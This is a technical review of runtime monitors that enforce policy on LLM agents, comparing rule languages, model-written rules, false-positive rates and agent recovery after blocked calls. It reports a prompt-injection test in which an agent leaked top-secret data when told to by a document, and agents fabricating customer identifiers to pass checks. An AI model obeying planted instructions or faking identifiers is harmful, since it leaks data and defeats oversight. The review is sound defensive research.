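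Agent-C has no "next" operator. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that its predicates, alone or combined, cannot refer to the event immediately before or after another, though the researchers could add predicates for this. Agent-C therefore cannot express Rule 5 unless a tool keeps the necessary record.

The language also lacks a general "until", which matters for rule 2. Suppose that all calls to the same tool have the same arguments. Before(P, Q) is then true if P never occurs or if the first Q comes before the first P. After(P, Q) depends in the same way on the last P and the last Q, and Seq(P, Q) on the first P and the last Q. So apart from whether each tool occurs at all, only the positions of first and last calls matter. In each row of this table, the two traces agree on all of these points:

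| Rule | Permitted trace | Forbidden trace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | send, read secret, approve, send | send, read secret, **send**, approve, send |
| 5 | edit, test, search, edit, test | edit, test, **edit, search**, edit, test |

No combination of Agent-C's predicates can accept the first trace in either row and reject the second without using the tools' data. Plain LTL can distinguish the two traces in each row because its "until" operator describes what happens between two events and its "next" operator describes what follows directly.

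Joining two Before rules causes a different problem. Suppose a shop wants its agent to look up the order, then check the payment method, before it makes a refund. The obvious attempt is

Before(refund, check_payment) ∧ Before(check_payment, look_up_order)

The second half applies to every payment check, including those in runs with no refund. An agent that checks a customer's payment method just to answer a question, without looking up an order, breaks the rule. So does this trace:

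check payment, look up order, check payment, refund

The last three calls are exactly what the shop wanted, but no lookup precedes the first check. The intended rule would need to nest one Before inside another, which the grammar doesn't allow.

Kamath and colleagues warn about this problem, but the formula they print has the tools in the wrong order. Under their definition of Before, it requires the second step to precede the first.

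They suggest requiring A, then B, then C at some point in a run by joining Seq(A, B), Seq(B, C) and Seq(A, C). This doesn't quite work either. The trace B, A, C, B satisfies all three predicates, since A precedes the second B, the first B precedes C, and A precedes C, but it never contains A, B and C in that order. AgentLTL's InOrder predicate expresses the requirement correctly.

### "Immediately after" without a next operator

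A monitor can enforce most of rule 5 using only past events. After an edit, it blocks every tool except the test until a test has finished. Dogwood can express this with "since". FORGE can do it by denying any other action that depends on an edit with no test in between. The agent can still stop after its last edit without running the test.

Agent-C could use the same approach if the editing tool reported whether any edit was untested. The developer would have to write one rule for each other tool, and an After rule could detect a missing test at the end.

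AgentLTL has a next operator, but it doesn't help with the built-in predicates, which have the same truth value at every position. To use it to require a test immediately after every edit, a developer first has to write two small functions that report whether the current call is an edit or a test. The built-in alternative, WithinSteps(edit, test, 1), checks only the first edit. It is also false if the agent edits nothing, so the rule needs an exception for that case.

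### Order and influence

Rule 2 says "after", but what the developer fears is that the confidential file has influenced the message. Most of the languages treat the trace as one sequence. FORGE records a graph in which an edge means that one event may have influenced another. Combining two of the rules in the paper gives a version of rule 2:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
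Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event carries the secret label if it is a sensitive input or depends on an event that carries the label. The second line refers to itself, so the label passes through any number of steps. The last line denies an external message that carries the label and has no approval.

Suppose one agent reads a salary file while another writes a public newsletter. If both agents share a single log, a rule that considers only the order of events would block the newsletter once the first agent had read the file. FORGE allows the newsletter as long as nothing from the first agent has reached the second. If the first agent messages the second after reading the file, the message carries the file's label, and FORGE blocks the newsletter.

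The graph makes less difference for a single agent. FORGE makes each output depend on every message in the history the model received, so as long as the salary file is in that history, everything the model writes gets the file's label.

Palumbo and colleagues tested such a policy with a GPT-4.1-mini agent that had an email tool and files at several levels of secrecy. A document contained an instruction to send top-secret data to an outside address. With only a prompt against leaks, the agent sent the data in all five trials. The policy stopped it every time and still let it email a harmless summary. But simpler rules, which compared the agent's clearance with that of the file or the recipient, did equally well. The test shows that enforcement outside the model works better than a prompt, but not that the graph was necessary.

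### Properties that no single trace can settle

Rule 2 is a substitute for a stronger requirement called non-interference, which says that changing a secret must not change what an outsider can observe. Imagine a clinic's agent that reads a patient's test result and then tells her employer when she will be away:

| Run | Test result | Email to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | "She will be away on Monday." |
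| 2 | positive | "She will be away on Tuesday." |

Neither email contains the result, but an employer who knows the pattern can infer it from the day. The problem cannot be detected from Run 1 alone, because an agent that always wrote "Monday" would produce the same trace.

Hyperproperties are properties that depend on comparing traces with each other. Elkoussy and Perez note that first-order LTL can't express them, and give non-interference between parallel tool calls as an example. The other languages have the same limit as long as each rule is checked against one trace at a time, and adding a counter or a next operator wouldn't remove it.

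A developer could test for the leak before deployment by running the agent many times with different results in the file. A single differing email is weak evidence of a leak, because a language model's output can vary even when its input doesn't. During a real run, the monitor can only enforce a stricter rule about that run, such as "no email to the employer after reading the result". This prevents the leak but also blocks any harmless email the agent would send the employer after reading the result.

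### Duties, permissions and waivers

Organisations also have rules about who may grant exceptions. Deontic policy languages, whose name comes from the Greek word for duty, have separate concepts for these. Consider a hospital's agent:

- A permission lets it read the records of patients on its ward.
- A prohibition forbids it to email records outside the hospital.
- An obligation requires it to notify the head of security after it exports records.
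- A dispensation waives that obligation during a scheduled drill.

Such a language can also state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, for example when a court orders a hospital to send records that its policy forbids it to send. It can reason about categories too, so a rule about health data also covers laboratory results.

Cedar has only permissions and prohibitions. Temporal logic can express the obligation with its waiver:

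G (export → F (notify ∨ waiver))

But this formula doesn't specify who may grant the waiver or what happens if another rule forbids the notification. A developer would have to put these decisions into the functions that implement "notify" and "waiver". A deontic engine tracks each obligation from the event that creates it until the agent fulfils it or someone waives it. The engine can't make the agent notify anyone, but it can show which obligations are outstanding.

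Researchers have adapted one such language, Rei, to LLM agents. A logic engine outside the model checks both tool calls and messages between agents. The researchers support the design with examples rather than a benchmark, so they have not yet shown how well it works on realistic tasks.

### What the monitor doesn't record

A rule in any of these languages applies only to recorded events and to the names and arguments those events carry. If an agent calls a general-purpose tool such as "run_script" with the argument "cleanup.py", the trace doesn't record which files the script opens or what data it sends. A rule about "send" doesn't apply to that call, even if the script sends a confidential file. The same problem occurs when an ordinary tool has a side effect that its name doesn't reveal, such as when a returns tool also emails the customer's address to a courier.

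Schneider requires that the monitor receive every relevant step. Palumbo and colleagues also require that the facts it receives be accurate. Extra edges in their graph cause unnecessary blocks, while a missing edge can hide a leak.

A missing event can make a rule either too strict or too lax:

| Missing event | Effect |
|---|---|
| identification of the user | blocks a legitimate opening |
| reading of a confidential file | allows a forbidden message |
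| refund | makes the total too low |
| opening of a file | the file can stay open unnoticed |
| closing of a file | reports a violation that didn't happen |
| call between an edit and its test | hides the violation |

Developers soon notice the first and fifth cases, because the agent can't finish its work or its runs end in errors. The other four cause no error message, so the most harmful gaps in the record are also the most likely to remain.

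A developer can replace the general-purpose tool with several narrow ones, such as "read_report" and "send_summary". The trace then contains more of the information needed to check the rules, but the agent loses some flexibility. Recording lower-level events, such as file access and network traffic, preserves that flexibility, but the developer then has to work out which of those events amount to "opening an order".

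### The price of a richer language

Plain LTL is the easiest to check, but its formulas grow quickly when a rule involves many objects or counting, and people find long formulas hard to verify.

AgentLTL checks a quantified formula by substituting every value from a finite list. Evaluation always terminates if the custom functions do, but nested quantifiers multiply the number of checks. For example, a rule about every user-file pair requires 10,000 checks for 100 users and 100 files.

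Datalog is a good compromise for rules that mainly concern past events and the links between them. Evaluation always finishes when the set of facts is finite, and for a fixed policy the time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. On a customer-service benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median decision time of under a millisecond. Developers can also check a policy for contradictions and redundant rules before using it, although these checks may miss some problems in rules that refer to themselves. Outside functions weaken these advantages because they can be slow, and if one calls a classifier, the classifier's errors can make the verdict wrong.

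Agent-C's solver can also reason about possible future events, but doing so may cause a timeout. Wang and colleagues' Python functions can check almost anything about the run so far, but developers can't search these functions for contradictions as they can with Datalog rules.

Short rules can still be hard to read. The AgentSpec version of rule 2 is almost plain English, but a reviewer also has to read its two functions. Agent-C's Before names the later call first, so the order is easy to get wrong. The Agent-C paper itself reverses it in one example.

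A developer can often avoid the more complicated languages by changing what the tools record. If the refund tool includes a running total in each result, rule 3 becomes a comparison of two numbers, which a reviewer can check at a glance.

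## Who writes the rules, and how well language models write them

Every monitor described so far needs someone to turn a policy into rules. In most published tests, the monitor's developers wrote the rules themselves. A business using one would have to write rules for its own tools and policy. Several groups have tested how much of this work a language model can do.

### The work behind a rule

Suppose the shop starts with a policy document that it wrote for human staff. Someone then has to:

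- Choose the rules. A monitor of tool calls can't check every part of a policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026), whose rules are programs in the proof language Lean, covers only the part of each policy that such a monitor can enforce.
- Name the events. "Identify the customer" has to become a list of particular tools, and of results that count as a success.
- Write the predicates and the queries that fetch data, such as an order's owner.
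- Test the rules on calls they should allow and on calls they should block.
- Maintain all this. If the shop adds a tool that displays past orders, the rule about opening orders doesn't cover it until someone extends the rule.

The third task can differ a lot between policies. Palumbo and colleagues translated two customer-service policies into Datalog. The retail rules relied on the state of the shop's system, while the airline rules needed facts extracted from the conversation, such as the customer's reason for cancelling.

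Wang and colleagues count their hand-written AgentSpec rules:

| Agent | Risky cases | Rules | Cases per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 25 | 30 |
| Household robot | 250 | 12 | 21 |
| Self-driving software | 8 | 6 | 1.3 |

The paper presents the ratios of cases to rules as a sign that the rules generalise. But the code benchmark has 25 categories of 30 cases each, so 25 rules give 30 cases per rule by design. The rule count also leaves out the Python predicates. Some rules, such as those about copying and listing sensitive files, share predicates, but the paper doesn't report how much predicate code there is.

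The full policies in *LEANGUARD* for a shop, an airline and a telecom company comprise 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines, or about 13 lines per rule. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. Describing the tools can take more work than writing the rules. For a second benchmark, one policy template was enough for seven domains, but the tools needed 199 reviewed contracts, which specify each tool's arguments and effects.

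None of this measures maintenance. The generation experiments below also use a fixed policy and a fixed set of tools.

### Four attempts to translate an airline's policy

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, describe a monitor that uses the same SMT solver as Agent-C. They tested it on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy has 1,242 words, and the agent has 13 tools. They tried four ways to translate the policy into solver code:

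1. A language model wrote the code directly. This failed consistently because of syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules.
2. The model also received the solver's error messages and repaired its code. The resulting 50 to 60 lines ran, but they left out many essential constraints.
3. An automated-reasoning tool from AWS produced about 600 lines. A language model acting as judge estimated that they covered 95% of the policy, but many rules were too loose.
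4. The researchers gave the AWS tool extra instructions and corrected its output by hand. They added missing definitions, converted timestamps and tightened loose rules.

They used only the fourth version in their tests.

One of the loose rules from the third attempt concerned cancellations. The policy allows a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking. In simplified form, the tool's translation was

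booked_within_24h → can_cancel

This is valid logic, and it looks like the English sentence. But it has no effect on later cancellations. Before the agent cancels a flight, the monitor adds the statement "can_cancel" to the constraints and asks the solver whether they can all be true together. With this rule alone, the results are:

| Booked | Is booked_within_24h true? | Value of can_cancel | Solver's answer |
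|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours ago | yes | must be true | satisfiable, so the call runs |
| 30 hours ago | no | can be true or false | satisfiable, so the call runs |

The rule can never block a cancellation. A correct version reverses the arrow and lists the policy's exceptions:

can_cancel → booked_within_24h ∨ other_ground

"other_ground" stands for the remaining reasons the policy accepts, such as the airline having cancelled the flight. If the booking is 30 hours old and no other ground applies, "can_cancel" has to be false, and the monitor blocks the call.

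A human reader adds the missing "only" without noticing. Winston and colleagues observe that policies often rely on such unstated prohibitions. The effect of the omission depends on the rule language. In Cedar, a rule that permits cancellation within 24 hours would be enough, because the gateway denies any call that no "permit" rule covers, but the solver accepts anything the constraints don't exclude. People make this mistake too, since ShieldAgent's translation prompt contains the same kind of reversed implication.

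In the tests, GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. GPT-4o read the conversation and supplied the values the solver needed, such as the time of a booking. When the solver rejected a call, the agent received the conflicting constraints as an explanation and could revise its plan up to three times.

With the monitor, the share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer valid calls. Overall success was slightly higher and more consistent. As the number of attempts at a task rose from one to four, the probability that all of them succeeded fell by 26% with the monitor and by 40% without it.

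These results probably overstate how well the rules work. Winston and colleagues found some of the loose rules by running the benchmark and fixing what went wrong, so the final rules were partly tuned to the test.

### A compiler for guard code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) splits the translation into two stages. In the first, a language model finds the policy passages that apply to each tool and breaks them into small requirements. It sets aside requirements that can't be checked before the call, and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests for the rest. In the second, a model turns the examples into tests and writes a Python function for each tool. It revises the function until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. At run time, the function can examine the call's arguments and the conversation, and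 query other tools for data.

For the first stage, the researchers mapped the original τ-bench airline policy to its 14 tools themselves and compared GPT-4o's mapping with theirs. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.88 (88% of the passages it selected were correct) and a recall of 0.77 (it found 77% of the passages in the researchers' mapping). Its combined score was 0.80, which fell to between 0.65 and 0.73 when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document, as might happen with a real company handbook.

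Zwerdling and colleagues consider missed passages the more serious problem, because an expert can more easily delete a wrong passage than notice a missing one. They therefore built an interface that shows the expert the parts of the document that no tool's rules cover.

For the second stage, they wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change data. Of these, 25 contain a permitted request and 36 a forbidden one.

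| Model that wrote the code | Passages selected by | Tests passed, averaged over tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | researchers | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | researchers | 80% |
| GPT-4o | researchers | 31% |

The share of tests that GPT-4.1's code passed ranged from 54% to 100%, depending on the tool. The failure rate was higher on permitted requests, which the researchers attribute to invented code that kept the function from finishing.

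The hand-written tests are stronger evidence than the generated ones because the generated tests and the code come from the same reading of the policy. If the model overlooks the 24-hour limit in the first stage, neither the generated tests nor the function will include it, and the function can still pass all of those tests.

The researchers then ran an agent on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The fully automatic guards raised the average success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. Imperfect guards can thus still be useful, but these tasks provide little evidence of how often the guards would obstruct a legitimate request.

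### AgentSpec rules by o1

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules and their Python predicates. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules. For the code agent and the robot, the prompt also included a tenth of the benchmark's risky cases, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest.

| Agent | Cases in the benchmark | Cases in the prompt | Rules generated | Risky cases stopped |
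|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 75 | 25 | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 250 | 25 | 10 | 95.56% |
| Self-driving software | 8 | 0 | 6 | 5 of 8 |

The model, o1, had considerable help choosing the rules. It received the benchmark's risk descriptions for code, ten guidelines the researchers had summarised from the robot cases, and the traffic laws for driving. The experiment therefore mainly shows how well o1 can turn a known danger into a rule.

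The 87.26% for code isn't comparable with the result for hand-written rules, because the two percentages must have different denominators. The 87.26% corresponds to 589 of the 675 test cases, but in the test of hand-written rules, the agent proposed only 422 programs across all 750 cases.

For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision is normally the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of risky cases that the rules catch. But the paper also states that the rules stopped 95.56% of the risky cases, which would make that figure the recall.

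The paper probably swapped the labels for precision and recall. Without the 25 examples, 225 risky cases remain, and catching 215 of them would give the published 95.56% as recall. If the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks, 215 of 303 alarms would be correct, which gives the published 70.96% as precision. The generated rules would then have missed few risky cases, but nearly three in ten alarms would have been for safe tasks. With the paper's own labels, almost every alarm would be right, but the rules would miss 29% of risky cases.

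In the driving test, even some successful rules were crude. The model's collision rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusts the car's distances.

### Agent-C rules by Claude Sonnet 4.5

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the English retail policy and had it write the Agent-C rules. On the ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B reached 100% compliance and 42.11% utility with these rules, the same as with the hand-written ones.

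The rules differed, and the generated ones tended to repeat checks that the rules for other tools already covered. The equal utility suggests that this redundancy did no harm on these tasks. The 100% is less informative, because Agent-C reaches it with any rules if the same rules are used for scoring.

The experiment also tested only one agent model on one benchmark and left out the adversarial tasks. Ordinary customers seldom look for loopholes, so a generated refund rule could be too generous without affecting either figure.

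### Kinds of mistakes

The failures in these experiments fall into a few types:

| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to examples | o1 recognised the configuration files named in its examples but not similar ones | misses dangers |
| Banning an action outright | o1 forbade the robot to pour anything, even water onto a houseplant | blocks harmless work |
| Missing condition | o1 limited the car's speed to 30 km/h only in the fast lane | misses dangers |
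| Permission without a prohibition | the AWS tool allowed cancellation within 24 hours but didn't forbid it later | misses dangers |
| Wrong link between words and tools | a model links "identify the customer" to a tool that only displays a profile (invented example) | either |

Some errors come from vague instructions. The model banned pouring when given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", which doesn't specify which results are unsafe. Wang and colleagues conclude that people need to state requirements more precisely. That wouldn't fix every error, though. Another generated rule didn't classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat, which requires knowledge about the object.

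*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) presents a benchmark called VLTL-Bench. Like Yang and colleagues' robot system, it separates translating a sentence with placeholders from grounding, which connects each placeholder to a condition in a particular environment. The benchmark has separate reference answers for the two steps, and tests on it showed a "severe accuracy decline when grounding is required".

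For the shop, the placeholder formula for "identify before opening" is easy to write. It is harder to determine which calls count as identification and which reveal an order. A model that gets these calls wrong can produce a rule that protects nothing, even if the logic is correct.

VLTL-Bench also includes traces that satisfy each sentence and traces that violate it. Software can run a proposed formula on both and detect some errors without a person reading the logic. The shop could do the same with the two traces from the first section. A rule that accepted the bad trace, in which the lookup failed, would be wrong even if its formula looked plausible.

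### Why a survey reports much lower accuracy

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that writing specifications is the field's bottleneck. Its main figure is the share of language models' translations that were semantically correct, which was only 24.8% to 34.2%. This figure measures something different from o1's 87% and Claude's perfect match, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

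The survey's figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that asks models to translate the description of a planning problem, such as how to rearrange some blocks, into PDDL. PDDL is a language for describing a starting state and a goal, not for writing temporal rules. Without training on the task, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4%, but a problem that matched the description in only 24.8%. According to Dantas and colleagues, the best model trained on the task reached 34.2%.

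Zuo and colleagues also use a much stricter test, which accepts a translation only if it describes the same problem as a reference answer. More than half of the benchmark's block problems contain 41 to 60 facts. If a model got each of 50 facts right 97.2% of the time, and its errors were independent, only about 24% of its translations would be completely correct.

The experiments with rules instead check behaviour on a sample of cases, so a wrong rule passes if it gives the right verdict on those cases. For instance, the faulty cancellation rule would pass any test in which every customer cancels within a day. A set of rules can therefore stop a high percentage of risky cases even when few of the rules are fully correct.

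The tests also differed in their inputs and models. In AgentSpec's tests, o1 received sample rules and a separate description of each danger, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o and worked from a short, tidy policy. The results therefore don't establish that three-quarters of generated temporal rules are wrong, as the low figure might suggest, or that the translation problem is solved.

Dantas and colleagues report that models produce valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. In Yang and colleagues' robot tests, some runs with unchecked formulas were unsafe, which suggests what such errors can lead to.

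### Reviewing generated rules

A proof can catch mistakes in a checking program, but it can't establish that the rule being checked matches the policy. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification from the policy, then a checking program in Lean and a proof that the program is consistent with the specification. If the specification contained the faulty cancellation rule, the model could prove that the program implements it, and the monitor would still let every cancellation through.

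Someone who knows the policy therefore has to review the result. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which generates whole workflows from policies, warns that the workflows may copy errors from the source policy or add restrictions it doesn't contain. Two rules in *LEANGUARD* are stricter than the written policy, and its evaluation counts the calls they stop separately. This is good practice because those blocks would otherwise look like prevented violations.

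The reviewer can sometimes check examples instead of reading formulas. She could use an SMT solver to look for a cancellation that the rules allow more than 24 hours after booking. If the solver returned an uninsured economy ticket booked last month, anyone who knows the airline's policy would see the mistake. Dantas and colleagues describe NL2Spec, a tool that steps in earlier and prompts the user to clarify ambiguous requirements while it translates them.

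There is little evidence about how well people write and correct rules. Wang and colleagues, Winston and colleagues, and Zwerdling and colleagues don't report how many hours they spent doing so. The survey mentions a user study with 12 participants, in which a model checker improved people's plans and their satisfaction. That study concerned planning, so it doesn't show whether a shop's policy staff could write or correct a temporal rule.

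Hand-written rules can also contain mistakes, such as the gap in Agent-C's refund rule, so a generated rule that matches a hand-written one may be wrong in the same way.

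## False positives, lost tasks and how far the results compare

A monitor with a wrong rule can let violations through or block work that the policy allows. Even a correct rule can leave a customer without help if the agent doesn't know what to do after a block. Published tests often report these problems under similar names, although they are different events:

- **False positive.** The customer has identified herself, but the monitor still stops the agent from opening her order.
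- **Lost task.** The customer doesn't get a refund that the agent would have issued, within the rules, if there had been no monitor.
- **Failed recovery.** The agent tries to open the order before identifying the customer, and the monitor rightly blocks the call. The agent then never asks who she is, so she gets no refund.

A false positive causes a lost task only if the agent can't find another permitted way to finish. If the monitor correctly blocks an action and the agent then fails to recover, loosening the rule would be the wrong fix.

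In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied recovery on τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The table compares their test with the tests of the systems in the earlier sections.

| System and test | Sample | Who wrote the rules | What the test measured | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chip, VirtualHome | 20 tasks | GPT-4 translated, experts checked | task success | 98% with the monitor, 90% and 94% without |
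| AgentSpec, RedCode-Exec | 750 risky cases | its developers | false positives as a share of alarms | 58 of 333 (17%) |
| AgentSpec, SafeAgentBench | safe household tasks | its developers | task success | 54.3% with, 58.6% without |
| ShieldAgent, its own benchmark | 1,555 safe trajectories | GPT-4o, from policy documents | false positives as a share of safe trajectories | 4.8% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 115 tasks, three runs each | its developers | tasks finished within the rules | 80.5% with, 76.5% without |
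| AgentLTL, synthetic procedures | seven models, 360 runs each per setting | software, from the correct solution | correct answers | 67% with block-and-warn, 52% with soft-block, 65% without |
| Sah and colleagues, τ-bench | 165 tasks, three runs each | researchers, in a prompt | success after a block | 21% to near 0% |

The success figures are averages, so they don't give the number of lost tasks. Suppose an agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks without a monitor and 62 with one. The monitor may have rescued two tasks and lost none, or rescued twelve and lost ten.

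### What a false-positive rate counts

The two false-positive rates in the table have different denominators. AgentSpec's 17% is the share of alarms that were false, while ShieldAgent's 4.8% is the share of safe runs that it flagged. The share of false alarms also depends on how common violations are. ShieldAgent caught roughly 87% of unsafe runs. At those rates, about 5% of its alarms would be false if half of all runs were unsafe, as in its benchmark, but about 85% would be false if only one run in a hundred were unsafe.

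False-positive rates also depend on the unit being counted. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitor for the written skills that agents follow, counts a harmless trace as one false positive if the monitor reports any violation on it, so a monitor that makes one mistake in fifty checks on that trace scores the same as one that makes ten.

If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls and its errors are independent, the chance that a run of 50 calls has no false positive is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The other 39% of runs meet at least one. The same calculation gives these shares for other rates and lengths:

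| False positives per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

Some runs succeed despite a false block. If the agent gets past half of these blocks, each call has a 0.5% chance of ending the task, and about 22% of 50-call runs fail.

Errors in rules are rarely independent, though. If a shop's rule wrongly rejects every refund to a gift card, it blocks the same customers each time and never blocks the others. Such errors affect fewer runs than the table suggests, but retrying doesn't help.

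Published false-positive rates per run vary widely. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports false positives in 4 of 250 harmless runs (1.6%) for an enforcer that relies on a language model. All four plans contained cautious phrases such as "verify user permission before proceeding", which the model mistook for a safety problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an earlier study in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded traces but raised false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. The tasks and monitors differed, so these figures don't show that language models make better enforcers than formal rules.

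### Why task success rises or falls

A block can help an agent finish its task if it returns a useful error message and the agent can try again. It can also protect the data the task depends on. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines a benchmark whose tools accept forbidden calls and whose score depends on the final state of the database. If an agent cancels the wrong order and cannot undo it, the task fails whatever the agent does next. Blocking the cancellation leaves the order intact, so the agent can still succeed.

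The scoring can also favour enforcement, as Agent-C's utility measure does by counting only runs within the rules.

The effect also depends on the agent. A very weak agent may not understand the error message, while a strong one breaks few rules and has little to gain. In the AgentLTL tests, block-and-warn greatly raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-31B but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.5-397B, which was nearly always right without it. But strength alone doesn't predict the result, since the weakest of the seven models also lost a little accuracy.

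Overly broad rules, such as o1's rule forbidding the household robot to pour anything, lower the task success rate. Forced termination lowers it even when the rules are correct, which probably explains much of the difference between AgentLTL's success rates of 67% with block-and-warn and 52% with soft-block.

Sometimes enforcement makes no measurable difference. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested several gates on τ²-bench and found no significant effect.

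### Do agents recover after a correct block?

Sah and colleagues compared an ordinary tool-calling agent with two versions that added a planner and a verifier. Every role used the same language model. In one of these two versions, the verifier's prompt included the policy rules. If the verifier rejected a call, the agent received the reason and tried again. After three rejections in one turn, the software executed the last proposed call anyway.

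In one airline run, the agent tried to change a customer's flights without checking her identity. The verifier rejected the call. The agent then apologised, asked for her details and completed the task safely.

Such recoveries were uncommon. Sah and colleagues give rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero on retail tasks. But these agents often failed without any block. In runs with a verifier, agents succeeded 21.3% of the time when there was no rejection or tool error, and 18.7% of the time when there was only a rejection. The verifier also confused identification tools with tools that change data, so some of its blocks were false positives. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of zero after a safety rejection is based on only three cases.

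The next table gives overall success followed by safe success, the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

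In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite this experiment to support the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, though they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. The experiment doesn't support that claim, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with one.

The survey also contrasts these low rates with the verifier's success at intercepting up to 94% of non-compliant actions. That figure must leave out many violations. With the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal on retail tasks in about 74 runs, and about 72 of those runs contained a violation. The three-rejection limit forced an action through in only 28 runs across the experiment, so the verifier must have approved most of the violating calls.

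Most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved invented identifiers. When a customer hesitated to share her details, for example, the agent called the identification tool with "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and according to Sah and colleagues, the tool accepted them. A temporal rule that requires a successful identification call would also have allowed this, since it doesn't check where the name came from. They propose a gate that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't obtained earlier in the session. For names and postcodes, the gate would also need access to the customer's messages.

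### Zero harmful runs in 17 tasks

Agent-C had no harmful runs on the 17 adversarial tasks in each setting. If the tasks are independent draws from the attacks an agent might face, and the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of no harm in 17 tasks is (1 − *p*)¹⁷, which is 5% when *p* is about 16%. The result therefore rules out only harm rates above about 16%, with 95% confidence.

Pooling the retail and airline tasks lowers the limit to about 8%. Running each task three times adds less evidence than three separate tasks would, because the runs share the same script. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same harm rate in every trial. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 independent tasks with no harmful runs. The calculation also assumes a random sample of attacks, but Kamath and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

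Larger samples are feasible. *AgentShield* (2026), a paper on detecting compromised agents that is unrelated to ShieldAgent, reports no false alarms in 485 harmless runs with GPT-4o-mini. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 0% to 0.79%.

Agent-C's proof covers every run, so the rate of harm from breaking a rule such as "identify before opening" doesn't need to be estimated from 17 tasks. The remaining uncertainty is whether the proof's assumptions hold. The 16% applies only to harm that the rules don't cover, such as a refund to a stranger's gift card, because the test results are the only evidence about it.

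The guarantee also doesn't cover false positives. A monitor that blocked every call would satisfy Agent-C's soundness theorem, because no forbidden call would run. Ruling out false positives requires the property Ligatti and colleagues call transparency, which Agent-C lacks because its solver can time out.

### Tests of AgentSpec and ShieldAgent by other groups

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* points out that most enforcement systems come with their own benchmark. Tests by other groups are therefore valuable, even though those groups are usually promoting a competing system.

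AgentSpec is a common baseline. In Kamath and colleagues' tests on τ-bench, it used rules written by Agent-C's developers and raised compliance well above that of unguarded agents, but fell short of Agent-C. *Soteria* (2026) compares AgentSpec with the Soteria system, which plans a task in advance and monitors its execution. Over five runs of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks within the rules and had no violations. The confidence interval for its completion rate lay above those of an unguarded agent and NeMo, another guardrail, but overlapped AgentSpec's, so the result doesn't establish that Soteria completes more tasks than AgentSpec.

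Soteria had three planning retries in this comparison, a limit set to save money and time. In its main test, it had eight retries and completed 60.0% of tasks. The nine-point gap between the two results may be partly due to chance, but it suggests that the number of retries can matter as much as the choice of monitor.

*VIGIL* also uses AgentSpec as a baseline, but tests it on labelled records of agent runs and counts each blocked action as a reported violation. This set-up can measure missed violations and false alarms, but not lost tasks or recovery, because the agent in a recorded run can't react to a block.

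Published figures for ShieldAgent are easy to misread. *StepShield* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' own result of 90.1% recall across six web environments. The re-test in *AgentAuditor* was of an unrelated safety judge, also called ShieldAgent. That judge did worse than the 91.5% accuracy its developers had claimed on their own test set, and *AgentAuditor* concludes that the original figure was probably too high.

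### The survey's 40% to 65%

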